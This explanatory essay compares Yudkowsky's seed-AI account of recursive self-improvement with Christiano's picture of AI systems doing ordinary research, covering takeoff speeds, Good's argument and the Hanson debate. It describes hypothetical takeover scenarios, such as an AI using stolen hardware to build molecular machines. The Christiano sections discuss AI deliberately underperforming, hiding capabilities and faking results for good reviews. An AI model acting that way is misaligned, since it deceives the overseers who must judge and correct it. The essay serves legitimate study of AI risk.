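# How AI improves AI: automated research work or a single system rewriting itself

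## The question and the people who argued it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that occurs because AI helps make better AI. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s and still disagree about how it would begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, described it as starting with a single AI system that becomes able to rewrite itself. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied that he expected AI systems to do research and development much as people do, and to gradually get better at it. The disagreement affects predictions of how fast the change would happen, how much warning people would have, and where to look for its start.

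### How a laboratory improves its models

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which together turn an input (a question, say) into an output (an answer). Nobody writes these numbers by hand. A computer program sets them during training, and most of the work of an AI laboratory goes into finding better ways to train. In outline, the work runs like this:

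1. Researchers propose an idea, such as a different arrangement of the network, a cleaner collection of text to learn from, or a new way of scoring the model's answers during training.
2. Engineers turn the idea into code, which may have to run on thousands of specialised chips at once.
3. The team tries the idea on a small model. Experiments compete for chips with the big training runs and with paying customers, so a laboratory can test only some of its ideas, and a good part of a researcher's skill lies in choosing which.
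4. If the small test goes well, the laboratory trains a large model by gradient descent. The training program feeds the model a batch of examples and measures how far its outputs fall from the desired ones. It then calculates, for every parameter, which small change would reduce the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this a great many times.
5. The team evaluates the result on test problems, compares it with the previous model and looks for faults. What they find suggests the next ideas.

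*When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and choosing what to try next.

Step 4 is already automatic, but the model being trained does not decide how to change its own parameters. An ordinary program, written by people, calculates the changes. When people speak of AI improving AI, they usually mean AI systems doing the work that staff do in the other steps. This report calls that work AI research labor, which includes the ideas, code, experiments and analysis that AI systems produce to build better AI. More AI research labor does not bring more chips with it, and the AI systems need chips of their own to run on.

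Laboratory research also divides by aim. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, for instance by finding a training method that makes them better at programming. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An alignment researcher might ask whether a model that behaves well in tests has taken on its developers' aims or has only learned what testers look for. Both kinds use similar code and chips, and the same people may do both. But a laboratory can make a lot of progress on capabilities while alignment lags. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers will probably be able to build valuable products without having solved alignment, and that commercial failure therefore will not force them to solve it in time.

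### Good's argument, and what "takeoff" means

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Later writers date the paper to 1965, though some catalogues give 1966. Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early.

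Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both end the passage just before it. The omission is a pity, because meeting the condition is roughly the problem that alignment researchers now work on.

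Good began with a machine already far more capable than people. In this passage he did not discuss what weaker machines might do for AI research before then, or how long the explosion would take. Much of the later argument is about these two questions.

Yudkowsky also separated Good's thesis from the broader idea that technology will speed up economic growth. His example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run copies of scanned human brains and the world economy grows fast enough to double within months. But nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest existing human, so nobody is using greater intelligence to produce even greater intelligence.

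The process Good described is usually called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The second part of that definition is the more important. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion forum for these subjects, explains that a system that only improves itself makes steady gains, while one that also gets better at improving itself gains more from each step than from the one before.

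METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to better AI, while others keep the term for cases where the feedback is strong. So two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

The same feedback loop can die out or accelerate, depending on its strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10 percent improvement in models helps researchers improve them by a further 5 percent, which leads to another 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to roughly 20 percent. If the first 10 percent instead leads to a further 12, and the 12 to more than 14, the gains grow each round. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models such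 loops using elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one percent. In its models, net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. The paper gives what it calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, although they appear to be strengthening. Part of its purpose is to list what AI companies would have to measure and publish to improve that estimate.

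Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to far exceeding human ability. The word also refers to the speed of that change. Writers call a gradual takeoff slow or soft and an abrupt one fast or hard. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades. Writers use different starting points. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), to the point when it could automate 100 percent.

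Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic output. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the dispute, he expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a "slow" takeoff, but he doesn't mean that there will be nothing to worry about for a long time. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even the start of a slow takeoff would have it doubling about six times as fast.

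### The people

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, focused on aligning very capable AI. In 2008 he and Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions adding up over decades or longer. Yudkowsky thought the decisive part could take anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

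Christiano argued the gradual side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", though Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He came to the subject from machine learning. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast that December, introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

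Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI who says he entered the field in 2013 or 2014, moderated the 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky and his critics. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, edited and posted the transcripts. He and Soares later wrote an essay defending MIRI's long interest in recursive self-improvement.

### The texts in order

The conversations ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021, mostly as typed chat on the messaging service Discord. MIRI's *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists them with dates and short summaries. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was Yudkowsky's main partner in the early sessions. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds on 14 and 15 September, resumed the following week, and finished with an exchange that ran from October into late November. MIRI published the first transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, on 15 November.

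MIRI's summary describes the two positions on takeoff at the time. Christiano held that the technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, already essentially existed in systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He expected developers to scale it up with more computing power over the coming decades, and its impact to grow fairly predictably. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive as a surprise, and that it would then very quickly gain the ability to save or destroy the world. MIRI is Yudkowsky's own institute, and its summary condenses many hours of talk.

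The transcripts need to be read with some care. Their editors left them almost raw. In a note introducing the first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main idea. He explained that his arguments change drastically depending on what the other person finds hard to accept. His 2013 report is a better place than the chat logs to look for a settled theory.

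On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong. He had tried several times to write an orderly account of why AGI would kill everyone, and instead published what he called in the preamble a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Recursive self-improvement is not its main subject, but the list prompted Christiano to write down where he disagreed with Yudkowsky.

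Soares and Bensinger's essay *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* came between the two, on 12 June. Soares outlined and edited it, and Bensinger wrote it. In the 2021 conversations, Ngo had questioned why Yudkowsky spent so much time on recursive self-improvement, and Soares had since heard the same criticism from people at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. The essay was a response to that criticism. It covers much of the same ground as Christiano's post but cannot be a reply to it, because it appeared a week earlier.

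Christiano's post followed on 19 June. He described it as partly a response to *AGI Ruin*, written in the same rambling style, and warned that he had mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them. He gives his view of how AI will improve AI in a few sentences of the fourth disagreement. His supporting arguments are spread across his other writing and the 2021 transcripts.

### What divides the two accounts

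Christiano opened with a long list of agreements. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He expected AI eventually to become wildly superhuman, with no strong technical obstacle around the human level. He wrote that once AI had a large impact, it would more likely take years than decades to transform the world beyond recognition, and that there was a real chance it would take months. The dispute is about three questions concerning how AI gets there.

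Yudkowsky and Christiano differ on whether the improvement comes from one system working on itself or from many AI systems doing the jobs of a research staff. Yudkowsky's 2013 sketch of an intelligence explosion follows the first machine to achieve lasting returns from improving its own intelligence, for example by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware. Christiano describes AI systems doing research and development the way humans do. The contrast is slightly blurred, because in the same report Yudkowsky preferred the word "agency" to "agent" so as to include well-coordinated groups. A workforce of AI copies that acts as a unit would fall somewhere between the two.

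**Threshold.** Does an AI system become able to improve itself at a particular level of ability, with little happening below that level and a great deal above it? Or does the ability grow by degrees, so that mediocre AI researchers come before good ones? Answering the question of form does not settle this one. A single system could slowly get better at editing its own code, and a research workforce could speed up sharply once AI can do the last task that still needed people.

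Another question is whether very fast self-improvement will arrive before or after AI systems can do superhuman work in other fields. Christiano, interpreting his opponent's view, wrote that Yudkowsky "appears to expect" the fast self-improvement to come first. The order matters in practice because the other fields include alignment research. If AI can make superhuman contributions to alignment before the fastest self-improvement begins, people will have that help while they can still use it. Otherwise they will have to rely on what they have worked out largely by themselves.

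## Yudkowsky's account of one system rewriting itself

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described the technology and work needed to create a smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed building a seed AI, a program that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, his announcement of a technical paper on the design, defined a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

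LessWrong's *Seed AI*, which credits Yudkowsky with the term, describes a program that starts with very little intelligence and rewrites itself many times, without human help, until it reaches human level or higher. Its developers would need to get the starting conditions right, but they would not need to know how to build a brilliant machine.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a seed AI is slow at searching its own memory. It reads the code that handles memory and works out what each piece does and which other parts depend on it. It designs a faster method, writes the new code, tests it and installs it. A competent human programmer could do the same for any program, but the AI also uses its memory when it looks for ways to improve itself. Its next search for improvements therefore goes faster or further, and may find changes it could not have found before.

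A program can improve its own code without getting any better at improving it. An optimizing compiler, for example, translates source code into instructions for the computer and makes those instructions run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own source code. The new version does the same job more quickly, but it has no new methods for speeding up code, so another pass gains little or nothing. Yudkowsky used this example in 2013 to show how a program could improve itself without starting an intelligence explosion.

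Yudkowsky was unsure how capable the AI would have to be. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough, but he thought a much less capable one would be too, since an AI could be very good at computer science but bad at charming people. His median guess was somewhere between an improved compiler and a fast version of the mathematician John von Neumann that worked on many lines of AI research at once.

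In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky expected the fastest growth to begin when the AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite a standard AI textbook as well as its own code. A commenter replied that in that case people might have years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky allowed for less warning, because he thought the AI might reach that level during a cascade of improvements that began with something more primitive.

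### Why better tools are different

People also use their inventions to invent more. Engineers use computers to design faster ones, and scientists build on earlier discoveries. Yudkowsky answered that the human brain, which does the inventing, has stayed much the same. A faster computer lets a chip engineer test more designs in a day, but it doesn't give her a better brain for thinking of them. A seed AI could also improve the intelligence that thinks of the designs.

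*Hard Takeoff* compares this with buying bonds. If the investment stays constant, the interest grows linearly, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the investor spends the interest on more bonds, the holding grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, so it grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). At 5 percent a year for 50 years, $100 becomes $350 in the first case and about $1,200 in the second.

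Yudkowsky later made a similar calculation about computer chips. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers they design. The next doubling takes 18 months, the following ones take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe these numbers, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thought research ought to go substantially faster once researchers could use their results to speed up their own thinking.

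Neither calculation shows that growth will be fast. Another reader of the 2008 post pointed out that m can take any value, and an exponential curve with a small m stays slow for a long time. Yudkowsky also claimed that a process fed back into itself would usually either die out or run away. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of the previous day, makes the same prediction, and a later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives the two outcomes as "flatline" and "FOOM", an onomatopoeic word for an intelligence explosion. For progress to continue at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

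One commenter objected that someone who couldn't calculate the trajectory had no grounds for ruling out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales make up a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside that part. This reply is reasonable if the AI already works alone. It is weaker for the early stages, when people do most of the improving and progress has to follow their timescale. The same commenter made this point and added that this period could last many years.

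### The codic cortex

Yudkowsky also expected an AI to have a special advantage at programming. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, picks out edges and shapes before a person starts to think about them. People have nothing like it for code. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes an equivalent sense for code that developers could give an AI.

Yudkowsky's example was a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads it line by line, uses knowledge of programming to work out what each line should do, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. The argument can easily be wrong, and then the program needs debugging. Unless the program is very small, the reader also loses track of how the pieces correspond and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do.

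An AI with a codic cortex would see as much of the code at once as its working memory could hold, along with larger features such as how cleanly the program divides into parts. It would notice a missing safety check about as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to build such a sense would be to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to learn how it behaves.

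The codic cortex would only perceive code. The rest of the AI would form ideas about the code and decide what to change. Yudkowsky therefore denied that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had a "chess cortex". It searched a vast number of positions but, as he understood its design, did not detect patterns that recurred across them. Garry Kasparov, the champion who played against it, had no chess cortex either, only an ordinary visual cortex and very good concepts.

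Yudkowsky's case rests on the analogy with vision, and he reported no tests. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* quoted his remark likening a human programmer to someone without a visual cortex who has to paint a picture pixel by pixel. The commenter thought that acquired skill mattered more than a sense for the medium, since painting with a brush doesn't come naturally either. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines a day until he learned about loops, the commands that make a computer repeat a step. He acquired the idea by ordinary learning, and it presumably saved him most of that typing.

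### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky was putting his main question in economic terms. If an AI uses its intelligence to find better algorithms or obtain more hardware, how much more intelligent does it become? He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, but noted that he wasn't offering the reactor as an argument by analogy.

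When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and these can split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For self-improvement, let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1:

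| k | Total improvements from the first one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Increasing k has a much larger effect when k is close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, while going from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit. A system could therefore improve itself for years with modest results, then start improving without limit after a change no bigger than earlier ones. Anyone who could measure k would have some warning. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that his reactor would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands thinking well enough to make a calculation like that.

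The formula also treats k as fixed. In practice k may fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements, or rise as it gets better at finding hard ones, and more hardware could also raise it. In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky noted that adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction even though each atom behaves as before. Similarly, an AI that was already improving slowly might cross the threshold by renting much more computing power, because every later improvement to its code would then run on more hardware.

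How fast this happens depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes, which left him time to shut it down after 28 minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, as fragments of split atoms broke down, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

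Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer quick returns, even when each was small. An AI benefits sooner from editing its own code than from building a new chip factory. He compared an investment that returns 100 times the money in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the money in an hour. If an investor reinvests the proceeds every hour, the second returns more than 6,000 times the money in a year.

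Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each gain is so much harder than the last that even millions of von Neumann-level AIs accomplish little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI does a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually enough for people to have some chance to react.

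The intelligence explosion needs k well above 1 and quick returns. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI improves itself, perhaps on stolen hardware, until it can predict the structure of proteins. It then orders custom proteins online from laboratories and uses them to build molecular machines, and then faster processors. He did not know what signs of ability people would see before the AI became superintelligent. He expected large returns partly because of evidence from human evolution and partly because of psychological research on how badly people reason.

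### Hanson's economy of many contributors

Yudkowsky attributed roughly the combustion view to Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 blog debate. According to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two also debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and MIRI published the debate as an e-book in 2013.

In Hanson's scenario, as Yudkowsky summarised it (he warned that he might have it wrong), many AIs are each good at particular jobs, but none can do everything a person can. The AIs and their owners trade knowledge and skills. Together they improve quickly, and the gains spread through the whole economy. Each AI gets most of its improvements from others and contributes only a little to the total, so none can improve much faster than the rest.

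National economies partly support this objection. Even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. Yudkowsky's own example in 2013 was China, whose economy was growing at about 8 percent a year while Australia's grew at 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. AIs that traded with and copied one another might stay level in the same way.

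In "Test Near, Apply Far", a post from the debate, Hanson also questioned the style of argument, writing that a new concept should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for distant ones. Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have served an observer before human intelligence existed. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to anticipate it. The concession shows that Hanson's rule can miss something important, but not that recursion is the right concept.

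Yudkowsky argued that the scenario's specialist AIs were unlikely to exist. To do biology research as well as a person, an AI would have to form hypotheses, plan and handle abstract ideas, and an AI with those abilities could learn many other jobs. He compared a human-level specialist to an economy that could manufacture only toasters. He also doubted that AIs could trade much. In 2008, nobody could buy a learned skill and add it to a different AI, because the programs were too different internally. AIs of the same design might be able to exchange skills with a fair amount of work.

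Yudkowsky also thought that one large mind would do better than many small ones, because a thousand scientists who talk to each other can't connect ideas as directly as one scientist who has read everything they have. His evidence included a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a "World Team" in 62 moves. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and the team chose its moves by majority vote. In an update, Yudkowsky added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, and acknowledged that this substantially weakened the evidence. He also noted that AIs in the team's place could have copied chess skill from one to another. A workforce of AIs could do the same, so the inefficiency of human crowds is a poor guide to how well it would perform.

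Yudkowsky's main reply was that if the leading project improves fast enough, the others have no time to copy it. A seven-day lead would make a project about 18 percent more capable than its rivals if ability doubles every 30 days, but 128 times as capable if ability doubles every day. An AI that far ahead would also have little reason to sell its discoveries, because it could gain more by using them first. This argument depends on large, quick returns, which no single AI gets in Hanson's scenario. The dispute over one system or many is therefore largely about k and the length of each round.

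By 2013 Yudkowsky had become slightly more open to a scenario in which AI projects share improvements, calling it "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected a single system to take the lead. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and Hanson had argued that successful techniques would reduce the variety of AI designs.

### If the system is a large trained network

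The loop begins with an AI reading its own design. Soares and Bensinger describe a seed AI as "simple, small, clean", and say it was reasonable to expect one in 2003, before training large neural networks worked well. A trained network has some source code, including the program that trained it, but most of what it has learned is in its parameters, which nobody can read like code. A codic cortex would help it with the programs, but the parameters would remain about as obscure as before.

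A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised this problem in 2008. They expected an AI's code to be short and already well optimised by people, and its mind to be a mass of learned connections with no visible order. Such an AI might be unable to rewrite itself but could still build a better successor. Another reader replied that, for an AI, rewriting itself and building a successor are pretty much the same thing.

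That answer is right for the growth argument. Yudkowsky's 2013 description of self-improvement covers an AI, or a population of AIs, that writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy server time. The formula 1/(1 − k) applies in every case. If a network finds a better training method, and that method produces a network better at finding training methods, the loop is closed even though neither network can read its own parameters.

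The expected speed holds up less well. A seed AI could benefit from a change as soon as it was installed, but a new network has to be trained first, which takes time and chips. Suppose k is 1.1, so that each round yields 10 percent more improvements than the last. The yield then doubles in a little over seven rounds. That is about seven hours if a round takes an hour, but nearly two years if it takes three months, which would give people far more opportunity to notice and respond. Some improvements would still be quick, such as better software for running an existing model.

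The success of neural networks gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. One network can now write code, translate and answer questions about medicine, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about narrow specialists. Many developers have also settled on the same broad kind of system, which fits Hanson's expectation that designs would become less varied.

In 2008 Yudkowsky also listed paths he thought AI could take. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't handle modifying itself, and they improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. Large networks have followed this path more closely than the seed AI path. He ruled out one continuation, in which the programmers push such a mind past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly,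 with no insight into its own workings and no intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's hopes for safety depended far more on an intelligible design. He thought he could make an AI reliably good for people only if it modified itself precisely and could prove each change correct, or at least not catastrophic. Nobody knows how to get such a proof from the parameters of a large network. A network that trains its own successor could still set off the growth he feared, but it would lack the safeguard he had planned.

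## Christiano's account of AI systems doing ordinary research

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the takeoff debate from Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten, reusing some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. He had large trained networks in mind, working at first alongside a laboratory's human staff. In the fourth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he makes four claims about how such systems will improve AI:

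1. AI improving itself will most likely look like AI systems doing research and development "in the same way that humans do".
2. Being smart enough to improve itself is "not a crucial threshold" for an AI, because AI systems will get better at it gradually.
3. Yudkowsky appears to expect extremely fast recursive self-improvement before AI can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research. This is "mostly unjustified".
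4. If Yudkowsky doesn't expect that order, his arguments about the alignment problem that people need to solve appear to be wrong.

A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others, so each needs its own support. The passage itself contains almost none. There is some in the interview Christiano gave Filan six months earlier and in his other disagreements, though he wrote most of those about other subjects.

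### Research of the human kind

Suppose a laboratory's newest model makes mistakes in long calculations, and the laboratory asks an AI system to find out why. A seed AI would look for the faulty part of the design. But a trained network has no part labelled "arithmetic", so the AI would have to work like a human researcher. It would give the model many calculations to see where the errors begin. It might then guess that the training text contained too few long examples, train a small network on text with more of them, and check whether the errors become rarer. If they don't, it would test another guess.

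Christiano explains why he expects this in his 23rd disagreement, which is about whether early AI systems will cooperate by examining each other's code. He thinks those systems will probably be too messy for that. They will be able to reason about code, including their own, only "by looking at behavior" and using the same kinds of tools and reasoning as people. An AI would then have no special insight into its own workings, and most improvements would need experiments, which take chips and time.

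Christiano's claim is about early AI systems. He complains in the same passage that Yudkowsky identifies important long-run considerations and then assumes that they apply in the short run, so he leaves room for later systems that do understand their own design. He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. An AI that could use good interpretability tools on its own parameters would be a little closer to a seed AI.

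How much an AI's research resembles a person's also depends on its training. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. In 2022, Christiano thought there was about a 50-50 chance that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, posted on LessWrong in December 2023, gives a reason to doubt that imitation will last. A model that imitates people has to match their spelling and style, because these count as much towards its training score as the facts do. A system trained directly on the task could succeed with far fewer resources. Developers already add training that rewards results, and the reviewer points out that this makes the system no longer a simulation of a human. It might also stop doing research in a human way. So far the work has kept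 a familiar form, such as writing code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code.

In his 15th disagreement, Christiano says he expects early AI systems to train on small tasks with short feedback loops, and developers to combine the resulting skills in big collaborative projects. In AI research, such a task might be making a piece of code run faster, which a timer can measure in seconds, or predicting which of two small training runs will end with fewer errors. Building a new model takes many such tasks. At first people would divide up the project, give some tasks to AI systems and assemble the results. Over time the AI systems would take on more of the tasks, and then the dividing and assembling too.

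In item 11 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that AI systems could practise safer tasks millions of times and then safely apply what they learned to building nanotechnology. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky wasn't discussing the kind of system developers were likely to build.

Christiano's account fits some parts of a laboratory's work better than others. Finding out whether a new line of research deserved a year's worth of chips takes longer than a few hours. If AI systems are trained on short tasks, people might have to keep making such choices for a long time, which could delay all the other work.

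### Whether there is a threshold

The second claim holds only if weaker forms of an ability come before stronger ones and the steps between them are fairly small. Christiano's third disagreement supports the first condition. He thinks training works against AI systems that hide what they can do and wait for a chance to cause trouble, which he says Yudkowsky often imagines.

A network might be able to design a better training method but deliberately produce mediocre designs. Training scores only the output, so if a small change to the parameters would improve the designs, gradient descent makes that change, and it keeps making such changes until the network performs closer to its ability. Christiano concludes that before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, other systems will definitely have done something slightly less impressive. By the same reasoning, a system that could invent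 a training method would come after one that could improve a human's method, which would come after one that could find mistakes in the code.

This works only where the training program can score the result. The reviewer gives the example of an AI that is trained in a field with plenty of data and then used in one with little. It could fail on purpose in the second field despite being able to succeed. Long research projects resemble the second field because a laboratory can run and score only a few of them.

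Christiano described a related problem to Filan, comparing a badly aligned AI to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee does a lot of useful work to earn those reviews but may also fake some numbers. An AI like this would have a strong reason to show its research skill. Training would reveal the skill but not the motive, which supports the case for gradual progress much more than the case for safety.

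The selection argument also doesn't limit the size of the steps, since even if every network showed everything it could do, the next one could be far more capable. Here Christiano relies on the record of other industries. He told Filan that when many people are working on something, they rarely turn out to have overlooked one small thing that makes a huge difference. An idea that helped as much as a tenfold larger computer would be exceptional, and such ideas become rarer as a field matures. He did think surprises were more plausible in machine learning than in aircraft design.

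A leap could also come if developers had been training only small networks and one of them suddenly trained an enormous one. Christiano thought this increasingly unlikely. Ten years before the interview, a training run used much less computing power than one graphics chip could provide. By 2021 some runs cost at least $10 million, which left much less room for a sudden increase in scale.

*Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of the lone-system picture, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of profit at stake. It lists a few exceptions, inventions that people could have made many years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that an industry can miss something obvious, but they are weaker examples of a leap in ability because they only improved existing products.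 A chain reaction would be a much stronger example. Christiano said he would be more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view if he saw occasional big wins, perhaps from small groups, in place of many small and predictable gains.

Another objection is that overall progress could change abruptly even if each kind of AI improves smoothly. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is the level of AI ability and t is time. Ability grows faster as it increases, following a hyperbola that approaches infinity at a definite date. Real progress would reach limits before then, so only the earlier part of the curve matters. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests using two such curves. One represents AI that helps research in mundane ways, such as through better tools. The other represents AI designed specifically for self-improvement, which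 starts out worse but later overtakes the first. Progress follows whichever curve is higher.

The two curves can cross only if the feedback is stronger in one than in the other, so the equation needs a constant: dx/dt = ax². Its solution is x = 1/(a(T − t)), where T is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. At any level x, the time left is 1/(ax). Here is an example with invented numbers:

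| Year | Mundane help (a = 0.1, T = 20) | Specialised self-improvement (a = 1, T = 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In year 10 the rate of growth rises from 0.1 to 1 a year and the time left on the leading curve drops from ten years to one, though the level of ability doesn't jump. Weaker versions of the specialised system existed throughout, as Christiano expects. Someone who looked only at the leading systems would have missed what was coming, but also measuring the second approach would have given them a few years' warning.

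The objection holds only if some specialised approach has much stronger feedback. According to the reviewer, Christiano's key assumption is that making AI good at self-improvement is no different from making it good at anything else. The reviewer mentions theoretical models that suggest otherwise but doesn't describe them, so for now the two curves show only that a sharp change is possible.

### Which abilities come first

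Christiano's third claim concerns a story he told Filan in his own words. A laboratory has AI systems that do biology, build factories or operate drones, and a human staff that improves them. AI first becomes very good at the staff's job. It then improves AI over many generations inside the laboratory, and the biology and drone systems improve too, though hardly anyone has used them yet. When the finished systems leave the laboratory, they use existing machinery to take over the world, perhaps within 45 seconds.

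Christiano answered that AI systems able to match people at AI research would also match them in many other fields. He expected a year or two of fairly impressive applications before that point, and another six months to a year of them afterward. By then, he thought, AI would be one of the world's most important industries, if not the most important. He imagined a $500 billion project at Google, with the whole world watching and the government treating the company as a strategic asset. He saw this as the biggest difference between his story and Yudkowsky's, in which the same process could happen in a small AI that nobody had thought important.

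But Christiano conceded that a laboratory understands AI research better than any other work, and that the rewards for improving AI would be very high. He thought it plausible that Google would use its project mainly to automate Google and some neighbouring firms.

His 25th disagreement, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, adds to this difficulty. There he gives several reasons why AI might become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulating people. Developers would train the AI mainly for research and give it research tools, and many AI systems would work on research together. These are good reasons, but they apply equally well when AI research is compared with medicine or law. If a laboratory puts most of its training and tools into AI research, AI may well get better at that than at most other things. This makes it harder for Christiano to say that expecting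 any lead is unjustified, though he can still say that the lead would be modest.

Elsewhere in the post, he guesses that less than a year separates a world where AI is involved only in research and development from one with "killer robots everywhere". Even a lead of several months in AI research could therefore matter, because it would take up much of that time.

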